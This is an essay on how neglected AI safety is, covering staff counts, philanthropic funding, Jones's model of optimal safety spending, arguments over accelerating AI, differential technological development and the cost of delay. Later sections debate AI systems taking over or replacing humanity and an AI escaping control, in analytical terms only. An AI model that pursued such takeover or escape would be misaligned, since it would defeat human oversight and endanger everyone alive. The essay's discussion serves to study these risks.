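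McAleese also missed people whose employers don't call themselves AI safety organisations. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI told him that the list left out a lot of academic work and many Chinese groups, and that it gave the centre 10 technical safety staff when it had about 18. McAleese agreed that he had used the number of people at AI safety organisations to stand for the whole field. Academic interest has grown. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300.

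Other errors make the count too high. The list has 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. Correcting such errors would remove a few dozen people, but including the missing academics and company staff could easily add many more. The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few thousand people is therefore compatible with McAleese's lower figure.

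A wider definition of AI safety would count far more people. AI companies pay people to stop chatbots giving dangerous medical advice, to block abusive images and to keep hackers out. Academics study whether hiring software discriminates against women. If another 10,000 people did such work (an invented number), the field would have about 11,000 people instead of 1,100, and would look only a tenth as neglected.

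Whether to include these 10,000 people depends on what you are worried about. Someone worried about AI escaping human control would leave out most of them, but might keep the security staff who stop thieves from copying a powerful model, while someone worried about the harm AI does today would keep nearly all of them. It would be misleading to use the narrow count to show that hardly anyone works on AI's dangers, but include discrimination and fraud when describing how serious those dangers are.

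### Who pays for it

Philanthropic money is easier to track, because many funders publish their grants. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform for funding charitable projects, lists thirteen main funders:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
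| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

The totals are rough. Some money appears twice, because funders give to one another, and Manifund describes many of the figures as best guesses. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based partly on grants that the foundation said in June it was finalising but hadn't listed publicly by 1 November. Its programme also covers AI's effects on young people, which a narrow definition of AI safety would exclude. Without the foundation, the 2026 total is $1.6 billion.

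Large grants also often cover several years. Kairos, which helps people start careers in AI safety, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. If Coefficient Giving counts the whole grant as 2026 giving, its total for that year will include money that Kairos spends after 2026.

Governments and companies also fund safety work, but no comparable list of their spending exists. According to Manifund, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Anthropic and OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The leading AI companies' joint fund for outside researchers is much smaller. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes awards totalling just over $5 million to eleven projects.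 The fund began in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now seems to be winding down.

The largest gap in these figures is the companies' spending on their own safety teams. If the hypothetical 10,000 extra people cost $300,000 each, they would add $3 billion a year and bring the total to about $4.9 billion.

### Hundreds of dollars on AI for each dollar on safety

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $390 for every dollar that philanthropists expect to give to AI safety. Excluding the OpenAI Foundation raises the figure to about $450. Including both the Foundation and the $3 billion for product safety, security and fairness lowers it to about $150.

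All three ratios exaggerate the gap, because they compare spending mostly on people with spending on buildings and machines. Suppose an AI company spends $9 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers. If a tenth of the researchers work on safety and use very little computing, safety gets 1 percent of the money but 10 percent of the researchers. The share of researchers is the better measure of how many clever people are thinking about each problem.

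The data centres are also used for much besides developing AI, such as answering customers' questions, storing photos and running other companies' websites. If only a quarter of the investment goes towards making AI more capable, the philanthropic ratio falls from 390:1 to about 100:1, or to 37:1 under the widest definition of safety.

But safety researchers need computing too, and a shortage of it limits which experiments they can run. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging organisations to ask for larger computing budgets, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). So part of the gap in computing does put safety research at a disadvantage.

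A large ratio doesn't show that safety gets too little effort, either. A car's brakes cost much less than the rest of the car, and spending more on them than on everything else wouldn't improve the car.

### Money is growing faster than people

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, more than in all of 2025.

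Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing faster than spending on data centres. The four companies plan to invest 77 percent more in 2026 than the $410 billion they invested in 2025, while the funders on Manifund's list expect to more than triple their giving. The companies invested about $720 for each philanthropic dollar in 2025, and the 2026 figures imply about $390. The gap in dollars would still widen, since investment would rise by $315 billion and safety giving by only $1.3 billion.

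The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly. McAleese estimated that there were 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, or growth of about 40 percent a year. That rate may be too high, because the 2025 count may include organisations that the 2022 count missed. When he reconstructed the history of the technical groups on his 2025 list, he found that their staff had grown by about 21 percent a year. Some organisations have grown much faster since then. Kairos doubled in size in six months, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, went from 6 people to 20.

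In 2025 there was about $510,000 of philanthropic money for each person on McAleese's list. If the field grew by another 40 percent in 2026, the figure is now about $1.2 million per person. Some of this will go to higher salaries and more computing, and some is for later years. But there is clearly more money than before for each person who can use it well.

People who can give money away well are even scarcer. A manager at Coefficient Giving wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year.

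One commenter on the post, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that his fund moves millions of dollars after part-time advisers have looked into applicants for a month or two. The manager replied that some groups wanted money from other funders to avoid depending on one, and that others could do some good with more money but not enough to beat the alternatives. The manager added that staff couldn't keep checking whether past grantees needed more, and that they spent much of their time finding people to start new organisations.

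If the manager is right, the neglect argument is now stronger for people than for money. An experienced researcher who could lead a team, or a good judge of research proposals, might let funders spend millions of dollars that would otherwise go unused. A donor who gives $10,000 may be funding a project that a larger funder would have paid for anyway. The best opportunities for small donors are probably projects that the largest funder can't support or hasn't had time to look at.

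### The smallest corners of the field

AI safety staff are spread unevenly across areas of work. On McAleese's list, organisations that mainly study the inner workings of AI models have 122 staff, and those that mainly test models have 100. Another 11 staff are at organisations that mainly work on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. These numbers are crude because McAleese gave each organisation a single label, so all 40 people at Anthropic count as studying the inner workings of models.

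MacAskill thinks the most neglected problems are now outside standard safety research. They include the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power, which could happen if AI let a small group run a country without anyone else's cooperation. Solving the usual safety problem might make this more likely, since an AI that reliably obeys its owner would also obey a dictator.

The available counts mostly fit his view. McAleese has no category for AI welfare, and his category for "lock-in", the risk that one set of values or rulers becomes permanent, contains one organisation with two people. But McAleese was looking for AI safety organisations, so he would have missed a philosophy department that studies whether machines can be conscious. Money is also available for some of this work. Manifund reports that Macroscopic funds AI welfare, that Longview has had a private fund for digital minds,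 and that a new German fund lists concentration of power among its interests.

*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay by a researcher who works on getting AI to follow instructions faithfully, raises a related worry. The author says AI models are becoming better behaved, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. "The worst news", in the author's view, is that society is not getting ready for AI, and that governments are doing too little about biological and cyber attacks, economic disruption and threats to democracy. The graphs show the author's impressions instead of data, but they suggest that even someone working on the technical problem can think other problems are further behind.

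Whether a newcomer should choose one of these smaller areas depends on what there is to do. A lawyer could start working today on rules to stop an official from using AI to rig an election. It is much less clear what would improve an AI's welfare, because nobody knows how to tell whether it has any. That may be a good reason to fund research on the question, but it is also a reason to expect slow progress.

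Small areas can also grow quickly. Redwood Research had 10 of the 11 people in McAleese's AI control category. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. Anyone who chose AI control because few people worked on it in 2025 has reason to check whether that is still true.

### How much would be enough?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on saving a life when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its GDP during the covid pandemic, when the risk of death was roughly 0.3 percent.

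In his model, people choose what share of their income to spend each year on reducing a single risk of extinction from AI. The main version makes these assumptions:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if people spend nothing | 1% |
| Part of that risk that spending could remove | Half |
| Effect of spending one full year's GDP | Removes half of the removable part |
| Value of a life today | $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption |
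| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years |
| Value of future generations | None |

With these inputs, the risk is 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−*G*), where *G* is total spending over the decade, measured in years of GDP. More spending brings the risk closer to 0.5%, but each additional dollar reduces the risk by less.

Jones concludes that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around these values, and the best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In 65 percent, the best level was at least 1 percent of GDP.

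Halving either the risk or the value of a life reduces the answer to 8.3 percent, because only their product matters. The answer also falls if the spending is either less or more effective than assumed. It is 7.2 percent if a year's GDP removes only 20 percent of the removable risk, because safety is then a worse buy, and 12.5 percent if it removes 80 percent, because people can get most of the benefit for less. Counting just one future generation the size of today's raises the answer to 29.5 percent, the largest change in Jones's own comparison.

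### A problem with the 15.8 percent

The main result doesn't fit the values Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. Jones puts the value of the rest of a person's life, at the time the risk arrives, at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth about 0.4 years of GDP. People in the model therefore pay roughly four times what the reduction is worth. Jones says that removing *all* of the removable risk would be worth only 60 percent of one year's GDP.

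The trouble seems to be that his equation for the best share counts the cost of one year's spending, although the spending goes on for ten. Counting all ten years gives very different answers:

| Chance of extinction if people spend nothing | Jones's equation | Counting all ten years of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP a year | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

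With the other inputs unchanged, spending is now worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. On these assumptions, someone who accepts those estimates should still want to spend around 8 to 16 percent of GDP a year, while someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should spend nothing unless they also care about future people. Counting one future generation raises that person's figure to 4.9 percent of GDP.

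Even the results in which the best amount to spend is zero depend on a pessimistic guess about how much the first dollars achieve. America's GDP is about $31 trillion, and the model assumes that spending all of it would remove half of the removable risk. The first $31 billion would then remove less than a thousandth of the removable risk. But early spending usually achieves more per dollar than later spending. If the first $31 billion removed even 1 percent of the removable risk, it would be worth about $190 billion to Americans, six times its cost, assuming a total risk of only 1 percent.

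The model's results therefore depend most on how much good the early money would do, and there is very little evidence about that. In his *Discussion*, Danial Lashkari called Jones's paper "admirably bold" but stressed the "huge uncertainty" about its inputs. The case for spending more doesn't depend on this one model, though. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the far future.

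In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on AI safety is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1 percent of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Philanthropists expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, about 0.006 percent of GDP. Jones's minimum is nearly 170 times that amount, and more than 60 times the $4.9 billion total that includes product safety, security and fairness.

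His minimum may well be too high for someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent. But at Jones's value of life, spending another $1.85 billion would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in two million, even counting only the benefit to Americans. It is hard to be confident that well-chosen projects would lower the chance by less than that.

It is also hard to see how anyone could spend $310 billion well next year, since that would be about $280 million for each person on McAleese's list. Jones suggests that a tax on AI chips could raise money for safety research, but a government that passed one would still have to find and train the researchers.

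## If society underrates AI, why not speed it up instead?

Even if society underrates AI and the safety field is as small as the counts suggest, Barnett can still ask why that favours safety work over acceleration. People who expect little of AI will neglect its benefits as well as its dangers. They will put too little money into building it and train too few doctors to use it, and patients will die whom a better AI system would have saved. If neglect is a reason to fund safety, it looks like an equally good reason to fund acceleration.

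Someone who raises this symmetry objection can agree that AI's dangers are grave and that few people work on them, and still ask why its neglected benefits matter less.

### Innovators keep about 2 percent

Companies may spend too little on progress even if nobody underrates it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American businesses outside farming kept only about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers, because rivals copied new products and competition lowered prices.

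At that rate, an innovation worth $1 billion to society earns its inventor about $22 million. Some company will develop it if it costs $10 million, but none will if it costs $100 million, even though society would gain $900 million. An altruist who paid the $100 million would do a lot of good.

The estimate doesn't measure how much worthwhile AI research goes undone, though. Many innovations cost so little that 2.2 percent of their value is enough to make them worth developing. Companies can also spend too much when they race each other. Two companies might each spend $10 million for an even chance of winning the $22 million, and society would pay twice for one product. Safety research is also innovation. A researcher who publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models may keep none of its value, so the same reasoning supports paying for safety research.

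Keeping only a small share of the benefits also needn't make a company too slow, because the company may pay for only a small share of the harm. Suppose it keeps 2 percent of a new model's benefits and pays for 2 percent of the harm. If the model would bring $100 billion in benefits and $50 billion in expected harm, the company would gain $2 billion and lose $1 billion, so it releases the model, which is the right decision for society. If the expected harm is $150 billion instead, the company would lose $3 billion to gain $2 billion, so it holds the model back, which is also right for society.

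The company makes the wrong decision only when the two shares differ. If it pays for 0.5 percent of the harm, it will release even the model that does $150 billion of damage, while at 10 percent it will hold back even the one that does $50 billion. The share of harm it pays for is probably tiny for the largest disasters, but lawsuits and bad publicity could push it well above 2 percent for smaller harms that are easier to trace.

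### Comparing the next dollar

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources adds the same benefit. If society spends *S* on safety and *C* on acceleration (making AI more capable or more widely used), the next dollar does *kS*/*S* of good in safety and *kC*/*C* in acceleration. The constants *kS* and *kC* again combine importance and solvability.

Suppose people underrate AI by a factor of three, so that both constants are three times as large as people think. The next dollar then does three times as much good as they expect wherever it goes, and whichever use was better before is still better. So Barnett is right that underrating AI doesn't by itself favour safety.

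This comparison favours safety because *S* is so much smaller than *C*. If *C* is 1,000 times *S*, the next dollar does more good in acceleration only if *kC* is more than 1,000 times *kS*. The measured ratio of spending is lower, about 40 to 400 depending on what one counts. Even at 40, a supporter of acceleration has to believe that doubling all spending on AI would do more than 40 times as much good as doubling all spending on safety.

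But *C* may be large because AI is worth a lot. Imagine a society that believes *kC* is 1,000 times *kS*, and divides its money so that the next dollar does equal good in both by its own estimate. It will spend 1,000 times as much on AI as on safety. Whether safety deserves more than that depends on which mistakes the society has made:

| What people get wrong | Good done by the next dollar on acceleration | Good done by the next dollar on safety |
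|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| They underrate both threefold | 3 | 3 |
| They underrate acceleration threefold and safety tenfold | 3 | 10 |
| They underrate acceleration tenfold and safety threefold | 10 | 3 |

In the second row, people badly underrate AI and safety gets a thousandth of the money, yet an altruist has no reason to prefer safety work. This version of the symmetry objection is much harder to answer, because pointing out that the safety field is small doesn't help.

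One answer is that no real society divides its money like this. Most of the money for AI comes from profit-seeking companies, which will fund each kind of work according to what it earns or saves them. If they keep 2 percent of the benefits of AI but bear only 0.2 percent of the harm, they will spend a tenth as much on safety, relative to AI, as the imaginary society would. The next dollar spent on safety then does ten times as much good as one spent on AI, even if everybody's beliefs are correct. A longtermist can add that hardly anyone spends money on behalf of future generations. The neglect argument can therefore survive the symmetry objection, but mostly for reasons that don't depend on its first premise, that society underrates AI.

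### Where the comparison breaks down

The threshold of 1,000 holds only if returns are logarithmic. If they diminish more slowly, at the rate Open Philanthropy assumed for GiveWell's charities (an *η* of 0.375), acceleration is the better choice once *kC* is more than about 13 times *kS*. If they diminish faster, with an *η* of 1.5, *kC* has to be about 32,000 times *kS*.

Acceleration may not have diminishing returns. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, each advance could make the next one easier, and a dollar might achieve more in a large field than in a small one. Safety research could benefit too, if AI systems turn out to be as good at it. An altruist who expects both should ask which will gain more from automation, and that may depend on how easily people can check the results. It's easy to see whether a new chip design is faster, but nobody has an equally simple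 test of whether an AI would behave well if it had the chance to seize power.

The comparison also depends on faster AI being good. If it does more harm than good, *kC* is negative, and acceleration can't be the better choice no matter how neglected it is. Society's underrating of AI would then be a reason against acceleration, because each extra dollar spent on it would do three times as much damage as people thought.

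Doubt about whether *kC* is positive or negative has a milder effect. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 1,000 or −600 should use the average, 200, which cuts the expected value of the next dollar by four fifths. They should also discount safety work, since some of it leads companies to take more risks or makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The discount should be smaller if they can choose projects that are unlikely to backfire.

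### Mistakes that make somebody rich

Investors have a reason to act when society underrates AI's benefits, but not when it underrates AI's dangers. If hospitals would pay $100 million a year for an AI scheduling system that nobody has built, whoever notices can get rich by building it. Someone who notices that society underrates the chance of an AI-designed pandemic has nothing comparable to sell, because preventing the pandemic would also benefit people who refused to pay. Nor could they profit from betting that the pandemic will happen if it killed them.

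So even if people underrated AI's profits and its dangers equally at first, we should expect the mistake about profits to shrink sooner. An altruist who puts $1 million into a promising AI company may also not speed up AI, because another investor might have put in the same amount otherwise.

Spending only partly fits this story. Investment in data centres is enormous, as expected, but philanthropic giving to AI safety, which started from a tiny base, has recently grown faster. Very rich donors who are worried about a danger can evidently also correct for society underrating it.

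The argument is also limited because investors correct mistakes only about the value they can keep, which by Nordhaus's estimate may be just a few percent of the total. They have little reason to build an AI system that helps treat a disease of very poor people, or to assemble a public medical dataset that any rival could use. These benefits are neglected much as safety is, so the symmetry objection still applies to them.

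In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik, whose main aim is to reduce suffering, discusses a similar question about economic growth. He is unsure whether faster growth is good. Even if it is, he doubts that promoting it is usually the best use of money, because strong competitive and political pressures already push for it. He allows for exceptions where politics pushes the other way, as with opposition to immigration. An altruist who wants faster AI could look for similar cases, such as a visa rule that keeps researchers out or a regulation that stops clinics from using a diagnostic tool that works.

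Much of this work would spread the use of existing AI, whereas the gravest dangers come mostly from more capable systems. Someone could help clinics use today's tools and still oppose a race to build stronger ones. Some conflict remains, because clinics that pay for AI help fund the next model. But using "AI" to mean everything from a diagnostic tool to a superhuman scientist makes the choice between safety and acceleration look starker than it is.

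### Changing the order instead of the speed

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called this way of avoiding the choice *differential technological development*. It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He thought a ban could probably never stop a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. For example, we want vaccines and antiviral drugs to improve before biological weapons do.

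To see why the order matters, suppose a tool that helps criminals attack power grids will arrive in two years and a defence against it in four. Each year with the tool but no defence carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster.

| What changes | Attack tool arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 2 | Year 4 | 10% |
| Both arrive a year sooner | Year 1 | Year 3 | 10% |
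| All progress is twice as fast | Year 1 | Year 2 | 5% |
| Only the defence arrives a year sooner | Year 2 | Year 3 | 5% |
| Only the attack tool arrives a year later | Year 3 | Year 4 | 5% |

Bringing all progress forward by a year doesn't change the danger. Doubling the speed of all progress helps, as long as the criminals don't also work twice as fast, because it shortens the time we spend without a defence. But bringing one defence forward by a year shortens that time by the same amount and should cost far less.

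There is a precedent for changing the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) points to efforts to advance low-emission technologies to curb climate change. A government that subsidises solar panels wants clean power to become cheap before people build more coal plants, and isn't trying to slow the energy industry down. The paper proposes a similar approach to risks from AI and synthetic biology. In AI, that could mean funding software that finds and repairs security holes before criminals have models that exploit them.

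However, the principle leaves open where AI belongs in the order. Bostrom classed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as one of the technologies most worth promoting. He thought we would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early was "desirable" because it would reduce other risks. For instance, it could advise governments. It could also speed up nanotechnology, shortening the gap between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and a defence against them. But having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

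Twenty years later, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) described a policy of delaying advanced AI, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, while investing in safety research. It argues that because AI is probably the most dangerous of the three, delaying it by a year might reduce the total risk even if nobody can delay the others. So people who agree about changing the order in which technologies arrive can still disagree about whether AI should come early or late. The answer depends on how much danger AI adds, how much it removes, and how quickly safety research improves that balance.

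Tomasik's version builds on a proposal by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted progress on AI safety to outpace progress on AI's abilities. He wants the same for philosophy, social science and institutions that help countries cooperate. He asks us to imagine people in the Middle Ages developing technology so fast that they soon came close to building general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved quickly too, but they would have missed centuries of learning how to govern themselves, and would probably have made worse decisions about AI than we will.

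This supports caution only if society becomes wiser while it waits. Tomasik acknowledges that conditions might get worse instead, perhaps through another cold war. He also mentions the view that economic growth helps people cooperate because they can all gain at once, while in a stagnant economy one person's gain tends to be another's loss. His case for caution therefore depends on whether society gains more wisdom for each step in technology when the steps come slowly. He suspects it does, but his evidence is mostly analogy, such as that crystals have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

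### Would the same technologies arrive anyway?

Trying to change the order in which technologies are developed is pointless if that order is fixed. *Differential technological development*, a forum introduction to Bostrom's idea, raises the worry that people will eventually develop any technology that is feasible. Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded, argues in *The future of AI is already written* that the choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them is largely an illusion. Mechanize has an interest in that conclusion, since it aims at "the full automation of the economy". Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that differential development is achievable. He also has an interest, as a co-founder of another technology company, Workshop Labs.

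Someone can believe that technology follows a fixed path without welcoming where it leads. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay responding to Barnett and his co-founders, also leans towards technological determinism and gives that as its reason for worrying about AI. It argues that if governments no longer need their citizens' work, there is little reason to expect them to treat those citizens well.

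Determinism is also a weak argument for acceleration. If nobody can affect when technologies arrive, an altruist can't speed AI up or slow it down. Someone who thinks the order of arrival is fixed but the dates aren't can still favour speed, but they need evidence that distinguishes a fixed order from fixed dates.

Historical evidence that different societies ended up with similar inventions over centuries wouldn't rule out small changes in timing, which are all that differential development needs. Two societies can both invent a weapon and its defence while one of them has the defence ten years earlier. In the power grid example, a single year made the difference between a 10 and a 5 percent risk.

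Coordination is a more practical obstacle. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that countries may find it hard to cooperate enough to delay a risky technology, and Tomasik warns that if only some developers become more thoughtful, the others are more likely to win the race. This problem is worst for the half of the strategy that slows things down, whereas a donor can fund a defence against cyberattacks without anyone else's agreement.

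People choosing projects also have to know which ones are protective. Bostrom treats a development as neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it first. Much AI research may be like this. A model that finds security holes helps both the engineer who repairs them and the thief who exploits them, so whether defence comes before attack may depend less on what researchers invent than on who gets to use it first.

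### What happens when people catch on?

If society stops underrating AI, both safety work and efforts to speed up AI will get more money. The neglect argument gets somewhat weaker as it persuades people, because each of them makes safety work a little less neglected. That is good for safety, unless the same message leads even more people to build AI.

Tomasik sees this risk in popular science, which helps the public prepare for new technology but may also encourage more people to become scientists and make discoveries faster than society can handle. He guesses that popularizing pure mathematics or ecology is good on balance, but finds the question "murkier" for AI.

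He also gives an example of how education can favour the larger side. Suppose ten people support building disaster shelters and one opposes them. If education makes both groups a hundred times larger, there are 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents, and the supporters' lead has grown from 9 people to 900. If the danger from AI depends on how many more people build it than work to make it safe, someone who worries about speed could be making a serious mistake by telling everyone about AI.

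The answer is more encouraging if returns are logarithmic. Suppose society spends $1 trillion on AI and $1 billion on safety, and a campaign attracts another $10 billion for AI and $100 million for safety. AI gets a hundred times as much of the new money, but safety spending grows by 10 percent and AI spending by only 1 percent. Someone who thinks acceleration is harmful should still welcome the campaign, unless they think doubling AI spending would do about ten times as much harm as doubling safety spending would do good.

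Warnings have sometimes encouraged development. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt, in a letter written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt set up a committee to look into uranium. The huge American bomb programme came later, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible.

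In February 2023, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began.

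Regulation has followed warnings too. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and announced what is now its AI Security Institute.

None of this shows how much the warnings achieved. ChatGPT had come out six months before the statement, and it would have attracted investors and regulators even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The founding of OpenAI is better evidence of their effect, since it happened when general AI was a fringe interest and a few convinced people could make a large difference. Today investors have little need for safety campaigners to tell them that AI might be powerful.

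An altruist can therefore reduce the risk of encouraging development by choosing whom to tell about AI's potential. An investor who has overlooked it will probably invest more, while a health official who has never considered AI-assisted pandemics is more likely to prepare better.

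## What does a delay cost, and what does it buy?

Both arguments depend on how fast AI should develop, but the earlier model of overshooting assumed that the best level of caution was 10. To estimate the real level, we need to know what people lose from a year's delay, how much danger the delay removes, and whose losses count.

### One part in ten billion

Bostrom gave the standard longtermist answer in his essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If our descendants can settle other star systems, each year of delay wastes energy that could have supported a huge number of people. By his estimate, which Barnett cites, such a future could hold far more than 10^23 human lives. But stars burn for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes only a tiny share of their energy, while extinction wastes all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speed. His title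 referred to the loss from delay, but writers now often use the phrase for the loss from extinction, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out.

In Barnett's February 2024 thread, Greenblatt estimated that bringing AI forward by a year would add about one part in 10 billion to the resources available in the long run. On that estimate, lowering the chance of losing everything by one in a million is worth a delay of 10,000 years. A strict longtermist can therefore ignore the resources lost to a year's delay and ask only whether the delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Greenblatt thought it could do either. A year's delay might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might let a less careful country take the lead.

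### Is AI like an asteroid?

Barnett replies that AIs, unlike an asteroid, could settle space themselves after destroying humanity. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive at the time, but the resources of space would still be used. He has compared it to one generation ordinarily succeeding another, in which everyone alive also dies and leaves the world to others.

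He suspects that most people care less about the survival of the species than longtermists do, and illustrates this with a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and dies peacefully, and then conscious aliens take over. In the second, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. Most people would surely choose the first, but that mainly shows that they prefer a long, happy life to a short, miserable one. A fairer test would give today's people the same lives in both futures and change only who comes after them.

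AI could also cause human extinction without leaving anyone in our place. Toby Tremlett, commenting on Barnett's post, pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems can look after themselves. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would stop, and so would the AIs. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, doubted that AI minds would be enough like ours to build a civilisation at all. They might have only brief flashes of experience. If they had no experiences, the result would be what Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett replies that it is a mistake to think only biological brains can produce minds that matter.

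A commenter called Denkenberger argued that even if AIs have lives worth living, the choice between a future they create and a human one matters unless the two are worth almost exactly the same. A difference of 1 percent would outweigh everything at stake for people alive today. The argument can favour AIs too, because someone who expected them to make better use of the stars would have the same enormous reason to want them in charge.

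Barnett answered that Denkenberger was assuming that preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for good. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, he argued, prevention only delays the loss and has little effect on the far future. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control was likely, but said the stakes would be astronomical even if it were 99.9999999 percent certain.

We can test Barnett's reply with Greenblatt's figure. Suppose a delay lowers the chance of a takeover by 1 percentage point, and a future run by AIs would be worthless. If humans who avoid a takeover now have a 1 percent chance of keeping control for good, the delay saves an expected ten-thousandth of the future's value, which would justify waiting a million years. At Denkenberger's one chance in a billion, it would justify waiting only about five weeks. So Barnett's reply works for someone who is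 almost certain that human control will end, but someone who thinks this is very likely should still care mostly about the far future.

People who expect AIs to take over eventually can try to influence what those AIs are like. One participant in the 2024 thread argued that the first generation to build general AI has far more influence over the lives of later AIs than the millionth generation will. If so, ensuring that AIs are conscious and live well could matter much more than building them sooner. Christiano has written about how to make an AI a "good successor" if it escapes control. He distinguishes between wanting good things and being able to suffer, because an AI could do either without the other.

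Barnett objected that these effects could also wash out. If his opponents could count the long-term effects of safety work, he wanted to count those of acceleration, such as a lasting preference for large populations. That is fair, but a strict longtermist would then have to compare two speculative long-term effects, and would have no reason to go back to counting only near-term ones.

### How far ahead can anyone see?

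Barnett's more general reason for setting the far future aside is that he thinks we can predict only near-term effects with any reliability. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so he doesn't believe anyone could know the effects of an AI policy over billions of years. He thinks people accept this limit for everything except AI.

Charlie Guthmann replied that it depends on what you are trying to predict. Someone who had learned five million years ago that humans were coming could not have predicted much about the lives of chimpanzees, but they might have guessed that humans would dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees. The prediction that a more capable species tends to get its way is cruder than anything in housing economics, but perhaps safer.

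Guthmann also thought that Barnett couldn't claim ignorance about the harms of AI while treating its benefits as guaranteed. Barnett's case for speed depends on AI bringing great medical advances within decades, itself the kind of forecast he distrusts. He can reasonably say that this is less speculative than a forecast about the next billion years. But a takeover that kills everyone alive would also happen within decades, so his rule doesn't exclude it.

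### When waiting lets you learn

Even people who can't predict far ahead may want to delay a decision they can't reverse. Delaying lets them choose later, with more information, a benefit economists call *option value*. Kaplan's case for taking more time over AI depended on it.

Suppose a new AI has a 20 percent chance of being a kind that would kill everyone if released. If its developers first spend a year on a test that detects half of such systems, and cancel the release when it finds one, the risk falls to 10 percent. If the test can't detect any such systems, or the developers would release the AI whatever the result, the risk stays at 20 percent after the year's delay.

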